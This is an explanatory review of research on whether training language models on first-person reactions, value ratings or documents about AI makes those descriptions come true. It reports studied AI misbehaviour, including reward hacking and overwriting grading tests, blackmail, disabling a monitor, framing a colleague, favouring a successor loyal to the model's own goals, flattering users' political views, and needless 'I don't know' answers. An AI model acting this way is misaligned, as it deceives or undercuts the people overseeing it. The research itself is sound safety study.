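Aaron Beck, the psychiatrist who founded cognitive therapy, thought that a belief such as "I'm incapable" shapes what people say about themselves, their first thought when something goes wrong, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to ten language models in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained the models only on the first thoughts, then checked whether the other effects appeared.

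1. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from each of six beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on the 340 or so reactions for one belief. Every copy saw the same events and questions.
3. They gave each copy a questionnaire written by clinicians, with 96 situations and six possible replies to each, one for every belief. The reply to which the copy assigned the highest probability, adjusted for length, counted as its choice.

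The reactions almost never named the belief. An "incapable" copy might learn to respond to the late bus by thinking "I always get these things wrong", without calling itself incapable. The main analysis used 60 situations to elicit kinds of responses that the training had not: self-descriptions, rules for living, ways of coping, what one notices or remembers, and explanations of events.

Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7% of the time on average. Afterwards, the copies chose the belief they were trained on in 31% to 41% of the situations, depending on the model, a rise of 14 to 24 percentage points. They still chose some other belief more than half the time. The rise appeared for all five kinds of question in all ten models, and was about as large as the rise for first thoughts.

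### Could something simpler explain it?

Wu and colleagues trained further copies of three models on neutral reactions to the same events, because fine-tuning of any kind might have moved the answers. In every comparison, copies trained on a belief chose it more often than the neutral copies did. None of the questionnaire's 576 replies appeared word for word in the training text. Looser resemblance could still have affected the answers, but in Llama 3.1 8B they shifted by 15 points even on the one-third of questions where resemblance would have helped least.

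Training seems to have done more than make the copies gloomy or cheerful. If only their mood had changed, a copy trained to be "incapable" should have chosen "worthless" and "unlovable" just as often, and "incapable" would have made up a third of its negative choices. Across the models, the trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices with the same mood. The exception was "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Among the negative beliefs, these two were also the ones most often confused by clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the answers.

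One check counts against the theory. The researchers measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to give each reply when asked only to "Say something", and subtracted this from its score in the questionnaire. The shift fell from about 23 points to six and was no longer specific to the trained belief. So the model had mostly become more likely to express the belief in any situation. We would expect the beliefs of Beck's patients to affect how they interpret particular situations, so that a sense of incompetence matters most at work or in an exam, but the models showed no such pattern.

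### Saying "I don't know" to a question it can answer

Wu and colleagues also tested behaviour outside the questionnaire. They gave copies of three models 817 multiple-choice factual questions, with and without the added option "I don't know". On questions that both the "incapable" and "capable" copies had answered correctly without that option, the incapable copies were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it when it was added. In Qwen3-8B, for example, the probability was 20.3% for the incapable copy and 3.6% for the capable one.

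Both kinds of copy answered about the same number of questions correctly when they had to choose an answer, so the incapable copies had not lost the knowledge. They had not simply learned the phrase "I don't know" either, since it appeared in only four of their 343 training reactions. But because both kinds were trained, comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference came from one becoming more hesitant and how much from the other becoming bolder.

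The researchers had predicted which beliefs would affect which behaviour, and the results were mixed. "Worthless" copies were 7 to 15 points less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, such as rest. As predicted, this effect was larger than for the other beliefs. "Incapable" copies were more likely to stop trying after hearing that an answer was wrong, but in most of the tests "worthless" copies were nearly as likely to do so. Being "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own. Contrary to the prediction, copies with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfair share in a negotiation.

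Training was not always necessary. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model by putting the belief in the model's instructions instead, as a sentence, a short character sketch or a sketch with examples. In Gemma-4-E4B, the difference in "I don't know" answers was 12 points after training, seven with the single sentence and 13 with the sketch. In Qwen3-8B, it was 16 points after training and about two at most with instructions. The sketches named some of the habits that the questionnaire measured, which makes their effect on the questionnaire less surprising, but the effect on factual questions is harder to explain that way.

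This experiment comes closest to testing the developer's worry, and its result supports it. A model that learned to talk like someone incapable became less likely to use its knowledge than a model that learned to talk like someone capable. But this effect came from a general belief about the self, while a developer would probably train a model to report something much narrower, such as errors in long division. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a narrow admission spreads in the same way.

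### When the thoughts belong to someone else

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by attributing the flaw to someone else. Wu and colleagues used the same sentences in four formats and measured how far each model copy's choices shifted towards the belief. The table shows the average shift in percentage points.

| How the training text presented the reactions | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
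|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies in a conversation | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| The thoughts of a person called Sam | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

Sam's thoughts had less effect than the model's own replies but more than the thought record, which still had more than half the effect of the replies. The thought record was in the first person, so the word "I" does not explain the difference. Wu and colleagues think the effect depends on whether the model produces the reactions as its own replies, though the formats also differed in other ways.

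The copies trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam more than those about themselves, while the copies trained on their own replies changed their judgements about themselves more. But all of them changed their judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training. The risk-taking version of GPT-4o had similarly described "my friend Lucy" as a risk-taker. Training on someone's reactions seems to change a model's picture of people in general, including itself, so attributing a flaw to another person reduces the text's effect on the model but does not make the text harmless.

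### Giving a value a lower rating

A model can describe itself with a single number. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) gave three small models a questionnaire with 594 statements about ten values, including security, achievement and conformity. The models rated how strongly they endorsed each statement, from 1 to 6. For each value, the researchers fine-tuned a copy to answer "1" to every statement about that value and to keep its usual ratings for everything else.

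Nie and colleagues then showed the copies Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer for refusing. They measured how far the probabilities of the possible verdicts moved in the expected direction, compared with a copy trained on the same questionnaire with unchanged ratings.

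On their scale, a change from one verdict to its opposite would score 200. The average scores were 5.1 for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. These shifts are small, and GPT-4o had decided which value each post involved, though two people who checked a sample mostly found its choices reasonable. Still, the copies' moral judgements changed after training that involved only writing single digits.

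Conformity was an exception, because the copies learned to rate it lower but their verdicts did not move as expected. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules or holding back, while other values had statements about choosing, pursuing or improving something. They had GPT-4o reword the conformity statements to emphasise action, and reword the statements for three other values the opposite way. The table shows the results for conformity and for universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

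| Value and wording | Falcon3 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity, original (restraint) | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Conformity, reworded (action) | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Universalism, original (action) | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Universalism, reworded (restraint) | −0.2 | 2.2 | −11.8 |

A statement about doing something may transfer better because it is closer to an instruction about what to choose. But the rewording could have changed other things too. In one published example, it replaced "my own goals" with "clear personal goals", which made the statement less obviously about the speaker.

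The link between description and task also mattered in a text-based game. The game rewarded points, and in all three models the copies that had learned to rate achievement lower scored fewer of them. Lowering the rating for power had no consistent effect. The game also tracked power, but it recorded power-seeking and the harm it did, while the statements about power dealt mostly with legitimate authority and reputation.

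Raising a value's rating worked less well than lowering it. The average shift in moral judgements was 3.6 for Llama 3.1, 2.1 for Qwen3 and 0.6 for Falcon3. This may be because the models already rated most values highly, which left little room to raise them. A developer who wants to strengthen a good trait may run into the same limit.

### Documents about AI systems in general

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested Turner's worry by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. They wrote thousands of questions, each with two possible actions. In one, a model is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own.

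For about two thirds of the questions, the researchers generated articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faced a similar choice. They generated an average of about 2,800 documents per question for each of the two options. They kept the remaining questions to test whether the effect spread. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action before any chat training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
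|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| As found, plus documents about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| As found, plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports the worry, because the model trained on little text about AI behaved better. The third row supports it less, because extra documents about harmful AI made a small difference to the questions they matched and none to the others. Documents about good AI had a much larger effect, which extended to the other questions.

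The good documents called AI trustworthy, and often also showed an AI considering the harmful action and choosing the other one, with an explanation of why it rejected the first. There were nearly 3,000 such documents for each question, so the training was close to practice for the test. The other questions came from different sources but covered similar risks and had the same form.

All the models then went through the same chat training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the good documents chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text. Oddly, the model with the bad documents also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

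The earlier study did not use reinforcement learning or let its models act through tools, so it could not show whether the benefit would last in a modern AI agent. OpenAI tested this with the same documents and a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about harmful AI, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training that might have hidden the effect.

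On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had the same effect, and copies trained on either kind behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. The good documents helped more in a blackmail test, but the copy trained on the bad documents behaved best in a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the copies worked as agents, for example on impossible programming tasks that gave them a reason to cheat, their average results did not differ significantly.

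The two sets of documents did not have opposite effects, as they should have if descriptions simply made themselves true. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI safety may make the subject more prominent for a model, however the AI in them behaves. The experiment was preliminary and used one collection of documents, so a different collection could work better. For instance, training on Anthropic's documents about Claude's constitution reduced blackmail.

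### Writing about a flaw, or denying it

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic generated one set of documents about a Claude that often cheats to get a high score, and another about a Claude that never does. Both sets discussed cheating in general terms, without examples. The researchers trained several models on one set or the other before any chat training.

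In the largest model, cheating on office-style tasks rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. In Haiku, a smaller model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%, respectively. Not every model responded in both directions, and some of the "cheating" was as mild as pretentious language. But these documents contained no examples to copy, so they provide better evidence than the stories about well-behaved AI that a description can come true by itself.

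After training on the documents about an honest Claude, the largest model cheated less, but its written reasoning mentioned trying to get a high reward more often. Such mentions rose from 0.5% of the time before training to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the documents about a cheating Claude. Hu and colleagues think the rise to 2.2% happened because some of the documents about an honest Claude explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to get a high reward.

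Denying a claim in training documents can also backfire. *Social Priors* (2026), a study of what models learn from descriptions of AI users, cites work by Mayne and colleagues in which models came to accept claims that their training documents had marked as false. Its own documents therefore state what is true rather than deny what is false. On this evidence, a developer who wants a model to be honest would do better to write about an honest model than to deny that the model lies.

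More realistic chat training and reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the increase in the most serious behaviours, such as overwriting the tests that grade a program. Smaller effects on cheating and on flattering users' political views remained after some kinds of training. In a further experiment, the researchers took models that looked almost normal after chat training and put them in an environment that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat, but those that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude reasoned about rewards substantially more. A developer who stopped testing after chat training would have missed this difference.

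### Does a model become safe by saying it is safe?

Someone taking a course in AI safety reported on a forum that they had accidentally restored a model's good behaviour by training it on safe-sounding answers to questions about itself. They had earlier fine-tuned the model, a small Llama, on insecure code to make it harmful. The model may have become what it said it was, but this result alone does not show that.

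But almost any harmless training might have done the same. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, started with a version of GPT-4.1 that had become broadly harmful after training on unpopular tastes in art. To repair it, they trained it further on correct financial advice, correct medical advice, general knowledge questions, or recognising its own summaries of news articles. None of these methods taught the model to say that it was safe, but each lowered its average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The original model scored 0.03.

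Self-descriptions did have an advantage when the researchers used them earlier, during the harmful training. Mixing in GPT-4.1's answers to questions about itself prevented more of the damage than mixing in ordinary helpful conversations. This suggests that the content of the answers matters, at least for prevention, but the researchers tested this with only one model and one kind of harmful training.

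Tagade and colleagues also trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by the harmful version. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned on average than the harmful version, mainly in scenarios where it could disable a monitor or frame a colleague. Training on self-descriptions from the original model had no such effect.

The harmful self-descriptions seem to have made themselves true, but Tagade and colleagues acknowledge that *subliminal learning* might explain their result instead. In subliminal learning, a model passes on traits to another model built on the same original through text that has nothing to do with those traits. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have an unrelated model rewrite the self-descriptions in its own words. If the rewritten versions still made GPT-4.1 harmful, their meaning would be the more likely cause.

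### What makes a description spread

Whether a description makes itself true seems to depend partly on whether the model connects it with the assistant it later becomes. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the documents in a model's pretraining data. In each comment, the future assistant gave its view of the document, based on a list of values. A marker identifying the assistant as the speaker introduced both these comments and its replies in the later chat training.

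Models that had read such comments from the start made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. The benefit shrank when the chat training used ordinary answers that did not sound like the commentator. The model then still contained the commentator's character, but the assistant was a different character. Wu and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. When they questioned the copies outside the role used in training, the shift towards a belief fell to 44–88% of its original size.

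Researchers disagree about how early a description has to come. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, comments added only near the end of pretraining did not improve the model's choices in the dilemmas, and the advantage of starting early grew from about four points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. Tice and colleagues found that adding good documents in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout. However, their test was much more similar to the documents, and late training may be enough for that kind of test. In Minder and colleagues' work, late training was also enough for resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers.

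Other things a model learns can also weaken the effect of a description. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the reactions with neutral ones, the effect became less specific to the trained belief, and replacing them with reactions from other negative beliefs weakened it further. Examples of behaviour counteract a description even more strongly. In the trading-voyage experiment by Baines and colleagues, about 45,000 tokens of examples turned a model from fairness to profit, despite 190 million tokens of documents about the fair charter.

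Those few examples also made the model sensitive to cost. Before it saw them, it followed the charter about as often whether the fair crew was slightly or much more expensive. Afterwards, it followed the charter less often as the fair crew's price rose. A developer who tested this model only on choices where the fair crew was slightly more expensive could easily conclude that the description had come true.
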